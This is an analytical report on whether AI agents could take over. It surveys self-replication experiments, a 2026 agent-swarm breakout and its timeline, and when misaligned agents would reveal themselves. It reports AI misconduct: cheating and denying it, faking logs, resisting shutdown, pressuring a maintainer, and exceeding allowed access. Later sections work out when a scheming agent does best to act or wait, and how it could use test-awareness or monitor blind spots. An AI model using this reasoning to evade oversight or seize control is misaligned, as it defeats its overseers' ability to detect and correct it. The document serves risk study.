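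The ratings describe conditions inside a few companies, and even there oversight may be weaker than the company believes. METR's spring assessment found that monitors caught over 80% of misconduct, but in artificial scenarios. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, Anthropic's August report covers a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers. That gap had nothing to do with collusion, but it suggests that a company could also go a long time without noticing a missing monitor.

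Agents' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now score near the top of its best tests. If the same happens to tests of the skills needed for a takeover, evaluators will find it harder to say that agents are not yet capable enough, and any claim of low risk will have to rest more on oversight. Firms that use agents without monitoring them can't apply Anthropic's rating to themselves, because it depends on safeguards they don't have.

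## What abilities would a takeover require, and which do agents have?

METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. How long that stays true depends on which abilities are missing and how fast models are acquiring them.

To keep running against their developer's will, agents that wanted control would first need to work for long periods without supervision, obtain money and computing power, copy themselves, and survive attempts to shut them down. To overpower people, they would also need to influence the training of later models, persuade people, carry out cyber-attacks, acquire weapons or some other hard power, and keep electricity and chips coming if people stopped working for them. Few routes to takeover require all nine abilities. For instance, a hidden group of agents inside an AI company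 would already have computing power and might never need a copy on an outside server.

### Working for long periods

A takeover could last from days to years, and the agents would have to recover from mistakes and change their plans without human help. Researchers often measure this ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert.

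In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend.

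Test tasks have a clear end, and usually nobody tries to stop the model while it works. In the July attack, which was less orderly than these tests, the agents on the message board kept joint projects going for about five days, and newcomers continued the work of agents that had stopped. But a hidden group might have to keep a plan going for months, and there is no public record of agents doing that.

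### Obtaining money and computing power

Agents that leave their developer's computers have to pay for others or steal them. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats this as the first of four steps in self-replication. The others are to steal a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up), install a copy on new machines, and keep the copy running for a long time. In the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI gave these tests to five leading models. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tests were simplified, and the models are now more than a year old, so the results are best read as a minimum for today's models.

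The incidents of 2026 provide more evidence of agents stealing computing power than of agents earning money. The July agents, for example, used a hijacked cloud computer to reach the internet. Agents that steal computing power may not need money to pay for it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that runs its own language model on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra.

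The worm's model fits on a single chip, but a leading model would be much harder to host. Suppose its weights take up 5 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need eight servers, or 64 chips. An owner might overlook unauthorized use of one chip but would probably notice if 64 were suddenly busy.

### Copying themselves

If an agent runs on only one server, anyone who can switch off that server can stop it. Copies on other servers make the agent harder to stop, because people have to find and disable every one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could complete every step, from breaking into a machine to starting a copy there.

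Each agent received a single instruction to break into a server, take its login details, and install a language model with the software it needs to act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

| Model that did the hacking | Release | Successful runs |
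|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. A much smaller Qwen model, which runs on one chip, copied itself in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a longer trial, the researchers started this model once, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same on a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a fourth machine, in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

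The targets were easy, each with one simple flaw and no further defences, and Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* points out that the researchers planted the flaws deliberately. Guan and colleagues tested a worm on a more varied network of 33 machines, including Windows computers and household devices, but they also planted common flaws in every machine. In 15 seven-day trials, the worm copied itself to an average of 20 machines, and one line of copies reached a seventh generation. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Nobody was defending the network, and the researchers chose not to design the worm to hide.

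A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before defenders remove it. In Air and colleagues' laboratory tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in about 6% of runs at the third step of a chain. At that rate, a copy with time for 20 attempts would produce 1.2 new copies on average, and the population would grow. If defenders found copies twice as fast, leaving time for only ten attempts, the average would fall to 0.6 and the population would die out. Defenders could therefore stop the spread without blocking every attack.

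In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps. Anthropic said such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", as ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports. However, a model that small would probably be too weak to plan a takeover.

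Nobody has reported a leading model taking its own weights out of its developer's computers. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that agents have already broken into other systems and out of their own, and that full escape is still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

AI companies' safety policies have meanwhile given self-replication less weight. Anthropic originally treated it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. One argument for giving it less weight is that a copy with little computing power may be only a nuisance. But the change removed a formal trigger at about the time success rates in Air and colleagues' test rose from 16% to 81%.

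### Surviving attempts to shut them down

Some models have resisted being switched off in tests. Futurism mentions an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive when told it would be shut down, and other models that sabotaged the code meant to stop them. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. These tests examined willingness in staged situations and did not measure how long such a model would last against people looking for it.

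The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not robust ones. For that work, METR placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. Wiblin (2026) reports that Rein found overly broad permissions and gaps in monitoring, but also that models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

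In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI shut out much more capable groups of agents fairly easily once they noticed them. But those agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to survive beyond that, whereas a group that expected people to try to find it and shut it out would prepare for that.

Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, describes what such preparation might involve. The agents would need at least one "headquarters", a place where they could run servers that no one could switch off. They might persuade or pay people to rent the property, so that it officially belonged to humans. Or they might stay on a company's own servers and appear to be doing the company's work. Either method could expose them, because human helpers can reveal the plan, and the more work a hidden group does, the more electricity, money and network traffic it has to explain.

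### Influence over later models

AI companies often replace their models, so agents that could not win over their successors might soon face a stronger model working for people. To prevent this, they would have to alter the new model's training so that it acquired the aims they wanted, kept those aims through the rest of training, and passed its tests.

No one has caught agents deliberately shaping a later model's aims in a real company. The only possible case so far is accidental. A later model may have learned from notes in OpenAI's software store to look for other agents. Sourbut classes both infiltration by AI insiders and full escape as hypothetical.

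Access is probably not the main obstacle to agents shaping a successor's aims, since companies already let agents work on code and data for new models. Giving the successor exactly the aims they intend may be harder. Developers can't yet do this reliably, even though they work in the open and can start again if something goes wrong, and agents would have to do it in secret. Agents could skip this step if, as suggested earlier, a successor with similar training was willing to join them anyway.

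### Persuasion

Agents without bodies would need people to do things for them, such as signing contracts, repairing machines or ignoring an alarm. Karnofsky lists manipulation, threats and bribes as ways to get this help, along with honest offers, such as telling people that the agents expect to be in charge one day and would treat their helpers well.

The incidents of 2026 are a poor test of this ability. The software maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent pressured refused to give in, but one refusal is weak evidence about how persuasive models are. The July recruiters succeeded only with other agents, many of which thought they had already failed.

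If the people helping with a takeover knew about it, agents would also have to persuade them to keep a dangerous secret for a long time. But most helpers might not know. A contractor who installs servers for what looks like a trading firm only needs to be paid. Agents with enough money would therefore need less skill at persuasion, and their plan would be less likely to leak.

### Cyber-attack

Breaking into computers could give agents money, chips, private information and control over equipment, so it helps with nearly everything else on the list. It is also the ability with the clearest real-world evidence, from the July attack on Hugging Face.

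Speed may help attackers more than skill. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused worldwide disruption by exploiting a flaw that many organisations had not patched, although a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to exploit a flaw within days of its publication could act before most organisations have patched it.

Disabling a whole society's defences is still much harder than breaking into many companies. Sourbut notes that cybercrime already costs trillions of dollars a year, but people largely manage it by finding and repairing flaws about as fast as criminals find them. Defenders can use the same models as attackers. An attacker needs only one way in, but agents attempting a takeover would have to keep control of many systems at once while people disconnected cables, restored backups and replaced machines.

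### Weapons and other hard power

At some point people would probably use force against agents that were taking over, and the agents would have to resist it. They might do so with weapons, soldiers who obeyed them, or control of something people can't live without.

An older survey, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to become a global catastrophic risk in the near term, because they were expensive to make and production was limited. That conclusion is about armies deliberately building such weapons. Agents starting with no factories would face the same limits and would also have to hide the work.

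Agents could avoid much of this if people handed them control. Some AI models already have access to secure military networks, as noted earlier, and a model that ran a country's drones would not need to build its own. People's decision would give the agents hard power, and no test of the model's abilities would detect the change.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts saw a one-in-five chance that, between 2025 and 2030, AI would acquire dangerous abilities involving weapons or do enough harm to kill millions of people. That category is much broader than takeover, so a high estimate doesn't mean the experts expected agents to seize weapons for themselves.

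### Power and chips without human labour

AI systems depend on people to run power stations, maintain cooling systems and make new chips. Electricity is the more urgent problem, because a data centre stops soon after its supply fails and its backup runs out. Agents could last longer without new chips. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced any, about 60% would still work after ten years.

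Nobody has yet run a national power grid or a chip factory without human workers, and testing language models on computers provides little evidence of whether the models could do so. Robots would have to do the physical work, and somebody would have to build and repair the robots.

Agents need this ability only if people refuse to work for them. A group of agents that had taken control of governments could keep paying electricity workers, threaten them, or leave them unaware that anything had changed. But as long as the agents need these workers, people keep some power over the agents, because a strike could stop them even if a shutdown command failed.

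### Could numbers make up for intelligence?

Karnofsky argues that AI systems with human-level skill could take over if there were enough copies of them. He assumes for the sake of argument that they can plan and do research about as well as people, and that they work together against humanity. Many accounts of takeover instead assume a system far more intelligent than people, which could invent weapons that nobody could counter.

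His calculation assumes that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He supposes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year.

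That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky doubts that keeping the number of copies low would remove the danger, because as long as the world is full of chips, any system able to break into enough servers could copy itself onto them.

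Karnofsky, writing in 2022, imagined a model built around 2036. Far fewer copies could run today. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, it can run four of Karnofsky's copies, so 300 million copies would need about 80 million chips, more than any company has. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $1.4 trillion a year.

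Using less computation in training also reduces the number of copies proportionally. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 operations, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, the same method would give 300,000 copies. That would be a large workforce, several times the number of agents OpenAI launched in its July test, but too few to rival humanity.

Real agents may also cost more to run. At the assumed rent, each of Karnofsky's copies costs 50 cents an hour. The METR investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to have a model read roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 for each. That would pay for 600 hours of a copy's work, far more than the model probably spent on one transcript. Part of the difference may be that customers pay more for credits than the computation costs the company.

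A secret group could start with far fewer agents than there are people. The largest group in Cotra's account of a rogue deployment has 10,000 agents. They would cost about $44 million a year at 50 cents an hour each, or about $440 million at $5 an hour. The smaller sum would be fairly easy to hide in a large AI company's computing bills, and the larger one much harder.

If copies all have the same ideas, they are also less useful than the same number of people would be. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a program for drawing realistic light or a type of programming tool. They ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to one another. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs and the system accepted 117, so adding copies would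 have made the overload worse.

Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the future. If models become as capable as skilled people and much cheaper to run, a company could quickly have millions of them without any new discovery. The argument doesn't show that the number of agents now running is close to enough for a takeover.

### The physical obstacles

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American organisation that researches national security, examined whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

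Nuclear war did not seem to be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be able to revive the species. The team thought that a combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. AI could also make the planet uninhabitable with certain industrial gases, if it organised their production on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

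So the team did not manage to rule out extinction, but it judged that every scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. An AI would have to do four things:

1. adopt extinction as an objective;
2. gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
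4. keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of these. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Takeover is easier than extinction in some ways. Agents that controlled the world's governments could leave billions of people alive, so they would not have to hunt down remote communities or learn to manage without human workers. RAND's first and last requirements would therefore no longer apply in full. But some kinds of destruction would be less useful to agents seeking control. A nuclear war might break human resistance, but it would also wreck the power stations and data centres the agents ran on.

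The study and Karnofsky's essay disagree mainly about how hard it would be for AI to get what it needs to take over. Both expect it to need human help, at least at first. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of skilled AI copies would find some way to get that help, while Vermeer considers the need for it a major constraint. Vermeer's team makes a more concrete case because it worked through particular physical threats in detail. However, its three members could only assess methods they thought of, and the AI copies Karnofsky describes would have far more time to look for others.

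### What a group adds

Most tests measure one agent at a time, so they may miss abilities that appear only in a group. According to METR, the investigators of the July attack thought the swarm had reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even one that ran for a very long time. The agents built easier versions of many of their target programs and found a way to load them into the software store. They obtained information about the scorer and developed working tools for faking their records. They also maintained shared routes to the internet and eventually got administrator access to the store. These milestones concern the work on the scorer and don't include the break-in at Hugging Face.

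A single agent with more time might have managed some of this. But no agent could watch its own grading, so finding out how the grading began took at least two agents. The swarm could also run experiments that wrecked the experimenting agent's own task, whereas a lone agent would have lost its only run.

The investigators' judgement is an informed guess, since nobody has given the same problem to a single agent with an equally large budget. Anthropic made a similar comparison on a different task, which was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It compared 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, which shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, with separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

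| | Swarm of 45 agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Text processed | 27 million tokens | 6.5 million tokens |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | About 10 | About 3 |

The swarm's lead looks large partly because roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, because the swarm went wherever it expected to find most, built its own tools and specialised. An attacker who used both methods would find more flaws than one who used either alone.

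Agents can easily split up the search for flaws, since most flaws are each confined to one place and an agent can find one without help. Anderson suggests that coordination matters more in a real attack, where an intruder may have to combine several flaws. Models rarely connect findings from different areas by themselves, even when they know enough to. A message from another agent, such as a request to check for a particular kind of flaw, might supply the missing connection.

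Coordination can also fail when the parts of a job depend on one another. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts, mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted, but all the games were bad. A takeover would be more like building the game than searching for flaws, because a mistake by the agents handling money or communications could ruin the other agents' work. However, teamwork improved noticeably over a few generations of models.

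Developers still do little to measure what groups of agents can do. According to Anderson, the only such tests in the reports that companies publish with new models are some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and the business contest Vending Bench Arena. A company could therefore find that its model lacks an ability without knowing whether a thousand copies working together would also lack it.

### Which requirements agents meet

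In the table, "met" means agents have used the ability successfully against real targets. "Partly met" means they have shown it only in simplified tests, or on a much smaller scale than a takeover would need. These ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed.

| Requirement | Most relevant evidence | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long unsupervised work | Joint projects lasted about five days in July | Partly met; months of work not shown |
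| Money and computing power | Agents used a stolen computer in July and did well in simplified tests | Partly met |
| Copying themselves | Smaller models spread across weakly defended test networks | Partly met; no leading model has taken its own weights |
| Surviving shutdown | Agents could start small rogue deployments but not make them robust, and companies shut out the July agents | Not met |
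| Influence over later models | Earlier agents' notes may have affected a later model by accident | Not met |
| Persuasion | Recruiters persuaded other agents, but a human maintainer refused | Partly met; long-term help from people not shown |
| Cyber-attack | Agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face | Met against an ordinary company; not shown against the best-defended targets |
| Weapons and other hard power | Some models have access to military networks but no control of forces | Not met |
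| Power and chips without human labour | People still run power grids and chip factories | Not met |

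## Would agents reveal themselves before they could win?

Agents still lack several of the abilities a takeover would require, so some might want control before they could keep it. People would be safer if such agents revealed themselves during that time. These agents might try too early and fail, misbehave in smaller ways, or do nothing suspicious until they expected to win.

### Three kinds of early sign

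A failed bid for control would be the clearest sign. For example, agents might start copies of themselves on hidden servers, resist their developer's attempts to shut them down, and lose. None of the known incidents of 2026 fits this description, since the agents that broke into other systems seem to have done so to get help with their tasks.

Lesser misconduct is far more common. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models in a set of UK AISI hacking tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. This shows that models will break rules and deny it, but not whether they want lasting power or would try to take it if they had the chance.

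Other signs are anomalies that could have an innocent explanation. Patel recounts on the Dwarkesh Podcast that before the July attack, OpenAI's agents built a message board so large that it crashed the company's software store. The crash was a sign of unauthorised cooperation, but it looked like a software fault. The staff who dealt with it fixed a weakness in the store, apparently without learning of the board, which their repair happened to delete.

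### The case for silence

Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that the most dangerous agents would give no sign of danger. The more intelligent such an agent is, the better it understands that it should cooperate while weak, so its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable. People would see each version behave better than the last and might wrongly conclude that intelligence makes AI safer.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives another reason for schemers to stay quiet, which is that the discovery of one could damage the prospects of all the others. If people caught a model hiding its abilities or planting a weakness in a company's code, they could show the case to others as a warning and rerun the situation with small changes to learn what had produced the behaviour. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might therefore avoid all misconduct until they were extremely confident that nobody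 would catch them. People can set traps to make it harder for models to become that confident.

Such caution would also make a schemer less dangerous while it waited. It would have to give up what Carlsmith calls "early undermining", which is sabotage by AI systems that are still too weak to escape. For instance, a model might hide a weakness in its developer's software for later use, or produce safety research designed to fail. Sabotage like this would give the model a bigger head start when it finally acted, but it would also give people something to find.

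A model that only wants a high score has much less to hide than a schemer. In one of Carlsmith's examples, people ask a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Anyone can check for the banana, so a model that wants the reward will show what it can do, while a schemer might fail on purpose so that people underestimate it. A model that cares only about its current task is even easier to expose. For example, if it had learned to follow its curiosity at any cost, it would do so even in a test that it knew would lead to retraining. The July agents, which wrote down their plans to cheat, behaved much more like score-seekers than patient schemers.

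To hide its aims strategically, a schemer would have to consider how its conduct affects later training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* provides some evidence that models can do this. OpenAI reports that a model in training sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked OpenAI to leave its output out of training or give it a negative reward. A schemer would be unlikely to ask for a penalty that might change its aims, so these requests are not signs of scheming. But a schemer could use the same kind of reasoning to decide when to behave well.

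### The case for an early attempt

Waiting is risky too, because the developer might replace the agent with a newer model, or change its aims by retraining it, before its chances improve. Suppose a takeover attempt would succeed 10% of the time now and 60% of the time later, and that failure and replacement are equally bad for the agent. If it waits, its chance of success is 60% multiplied by the chance that it lasts until the later date with its aims intact. It should therefore act now if its chance of lasting that long with its aims intact is below one in six.

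| Chance of lasting until the later date | Overall chance of success if it waits | Chance of success now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% | Act now |
| One in six | 10% | 10% | Either |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | Wait |
| 80% | 48% | 10% | Wait |

If the developer has a 20% chance of replacing the model each month, the agent has about a 17% chance of lasting eight months and a 13% chance of lasting nine. It should wait for an opportunity eight months away but not nine. AI companies that replace their models quickly therefore give a misaligned agent a reason to hurry, which gives people a better chance of seeing a failed attempt.

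The answer depends on what the agent expects from its successor. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, but replacement is worth 0.05 because the next model might achieve a little of what the agent wants. With a 10% chance of lasting, waiting is now worth 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105, slightly more than acting at once, so in this example even the small value the agent places on being replaced is enough to keep it quiet.

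The agent's choice also depends on how it expects security to change. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and thinks better oversight will reduce its later chance from 60% to 20%. It should then act now unless it has at least a 50% chance of lasting until the later attempt. Announcing stronger defences might therefore provoke an earlier attempt, although that attempt would probably fail.

Rival AI systems could also lead an agent to act sooner. Suppose by the later date there are ten equally capable systems with different aims, and only one can take control. If there is a 60% chance that one of them succeeds, each has only a 6% chance, which is worse than a 10% chance now. The systems could agree to share control, but an agent would wait for its share only if it trusted the others and valued a tenth of the gains more than a tenth as much as all of them.

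All of these examples assume that the agent will eventually make an attempt. An agent that gets enough of what it wants by cooperating may never try, for the same reasons it might decline to join a plot.

Agents can also act early by mistake. Suppose many agents each have a true 5% chance of success, but act only if they estimate their chance at above 50%. Nearly all of them wait. The few that act are those that overestimated their chances most, and 19 out of 20 of them fail. This is good for people, who get a warning with fairly little harm. But people could learn little from these failures about how an agent that judges its chances better would do later. An agent with a realistic chance of defeating humanity would probably also be good at judging when to try, so agents too weak to win are the most likely to make this mistake.

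### What changes with many agents

More agents mean more chances that one of them will try to take control too early. Suppose that several developers have trained 20 different models that all want control, and that each has a 5% chance of making an early attempt. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one early attempt is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If people would notice only half of such attempts, the chance that they notice at least one is about 40%. But if all 20 models reason alike, either all of them make an early attempt or none does, and the chance of any early attempt is only 5%. For the same reason, thousands of copies of one careful model might add almost nothing to the chance of a warning.

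Other agents could also affect what people see. An agent with rival aims might report an early mover to remove a competitor and win people's trust. A patient schemer might prefer to stop the early mover quietly, since a public failure would bring tighter oversight of all agents. If the schemer succeeded, people might never hear of the attempt. If an early attempt seemed to be working, agents that had planned to wait might join it, leaving people little time to act on the warning.

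### Why the agents of 2026 were easy to read

Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the July attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, so they tried to fake the record of their actions but didn't disguise their reasoning. Investigators could therefore read in plain English that an agent was about to fake a command, and then see a command that made no sense.

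Cotra thinks this openness was probably fragile, because the agents might have been much quieter if they had expected human reviewers. Some organisations, including METR, do use human reviewers. The same models also work as chatbots that advise people about their families, so they understand people well enough to deceive them.

Later agents may have more reason to think about human readers. If developers train them on work that people judge, they could learn to treat people as a resource or an obstacle. Agents that became better at altering logs would leave investigators a false record. Models might also reason in internal numerical states instead of English. Investigators would then have to ask another AI what had happened, with nothing to check its answer against. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misconduct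 are already weakening.

Outsiders also learned of the July events partly by luck, because the agents attacked another company. Cotra warns that a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company could do far more damage without anyone outside noticing.

Cleaning up visible problems could make the remaining ones harder to see. Anderson argues that a company that removes the visible swarms leaves the hidden ones behind. Cotra describes a similar danger in training, where a developer might use a monitor to find runs in which a model cheated, delete them and continue. Suppose that 90 runs contain open cheating and ten contain covert cheating, and that the monitor catches 90% of the open cases but only 10% of the covert ones. Nine of each remain. The number of runs with cheating falls from 100 to 18, but the covert share rises from a tenth to half, and training still rewards the cheating that remains.

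Cotra would rather have developers fix the tasks that reward cheating and perhaps return to a version of the model from before the problem began. This still leaves some selection for hidden misconduct. A developer that withdraws a misbehaving model and tries new training methods until the misconduct disappears may have removed the problem or only hidden it. A fall in visible misconduct is therefore reassuring only if the monitors would also have caught hidden misconduct.

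### What a clean test result is worth

Safety tests should give good early warnings, because developers can place a model in dangerous situations without risking real harm. But recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that researchers have seen this in a range of models and tests. Models often remark that they are being tested, guess at the test's purpose and occasionally change their behaviour. Constantin reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

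Such suspicion would help a schemer less if the model also often suspected a test during real work. Suppose that tests and real jobs are equally common and that the model suspects 95% of the tests. If it also suspected 5% of real jobs, only 5% of the tasks it didn't suspect would be tests, and it could misbehave on those tasks fairly safely. But if it suspected 95% of real jobs, it couldn't use its suspicion to tell tests from real jobs. A cautious schemer would then have to behave well on almost every task, which would protect people for as long as the uncertainty lasted.

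Frequent testing could still catch a careless schemer. If it failed to suspect 5% of tests and misbehaved in each of those, its chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving would be 0.95^100, or less than 1%. A careful schemer would misbehave only after finding positive evidence that the situation was real, such as access to something a tester could not easily fake.

Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use, although models trying to look good for testers would be expected to do better. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose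 was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

These results suggest that tests of current models can produce false alarms, but they are less reassuring about schemers. If a model's behavior depends so strongly on what it thinks a test is for, a schemer that correctly guessed that a test was looking for misalignment could hide the behavior that would reveal it.

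A dispute over the Mythos 5 attack on a real software project shows how hard good behaviour is to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Successful training would produce this improvement, but so would scheming, by Bostrom's argument. To tell which it was, researchers would need to compare the models in settings where the models had no reason to suspect a test, which is hard to arrange because models suspect tests so often.

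Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret, even if the model says it thought nothing was real. In the simulated replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. An agent could make the same excuse in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the limits of fixed tests and the other methods the company uses alongside them, including monitoring of training and real use, simulated deployments, and audits that try to provoke misconduct.

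### Which routes to takeover would give warning?

Schemers that wait until they can win would give the least warning. They have a reason to avoid petty misconduct, do well in tests and stop one another from acting rashly. People's best hopes for a warning are that a schemer misjudges its chances, acts early because it expects its developer to replace it soon, or falls for a realistic trap. If all the schemers are copies of one patient model, even these may not happen, and the first sign could be the takeover attempt itself.

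A sudden swarm is likely to follow many smaller incidents, because agents with no long-term plan have no reason to hide their ordinary cheating. The episodes of 2026 are warnings of this general kind. But a developer can't use them to predict which group of agents will turn against people, or when, and an audit beforehand would find no hidden aim because none would exist yet. Once the agents turned, there might be only hours or days to respond.

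A rogue deployment would probably keep causing anomalies, because it has to survive for months, recruit new models and explain away the computing power it uses. Staff might notice missing logs, bills that don't match approved work, or a new model that behaves strangely around certain files. Each of these could also be an ordinary fault, like the crash of OpenAI's software store. Most would be visible only to the company, which might be relying on AI systems to investigate them. If the group had won over those systems, people would stop hearing about the anomalies even as the danger grew.

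Where institutions throughout society rely on AI systems, the amount of warning depends on how people lose control. A violent cascade of failures might follow smaller ones, such as a disturbance in which some automated systems fail and people restore them by hand. If many systems separately took small amounts of power over several years, people would also have time to notice and reverse each step, but not if it all happened within a few weeks. A nonviolent takeover might include no failed attempt to learn from, because the systems would follow orders until it suited them to stop. People could still see their dependence growing, but there would be no misconduct to alert them.

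## Would people recognise a warning and act on it?

Warning signs help only if someone understands them and someone with authority acts. OpenAI staff first saw such signs a little over six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the events of 2026 are a real test of how people respond to warnings.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. "Nobody" means that no public account mentions anyone noticing at the time.

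| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the software store | Nobody |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving one another notes in the store | Nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store, partly with help from the notes | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
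| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to the store and created their own accounts | Nobody until 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and its message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the store fail | Security staff found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator control |
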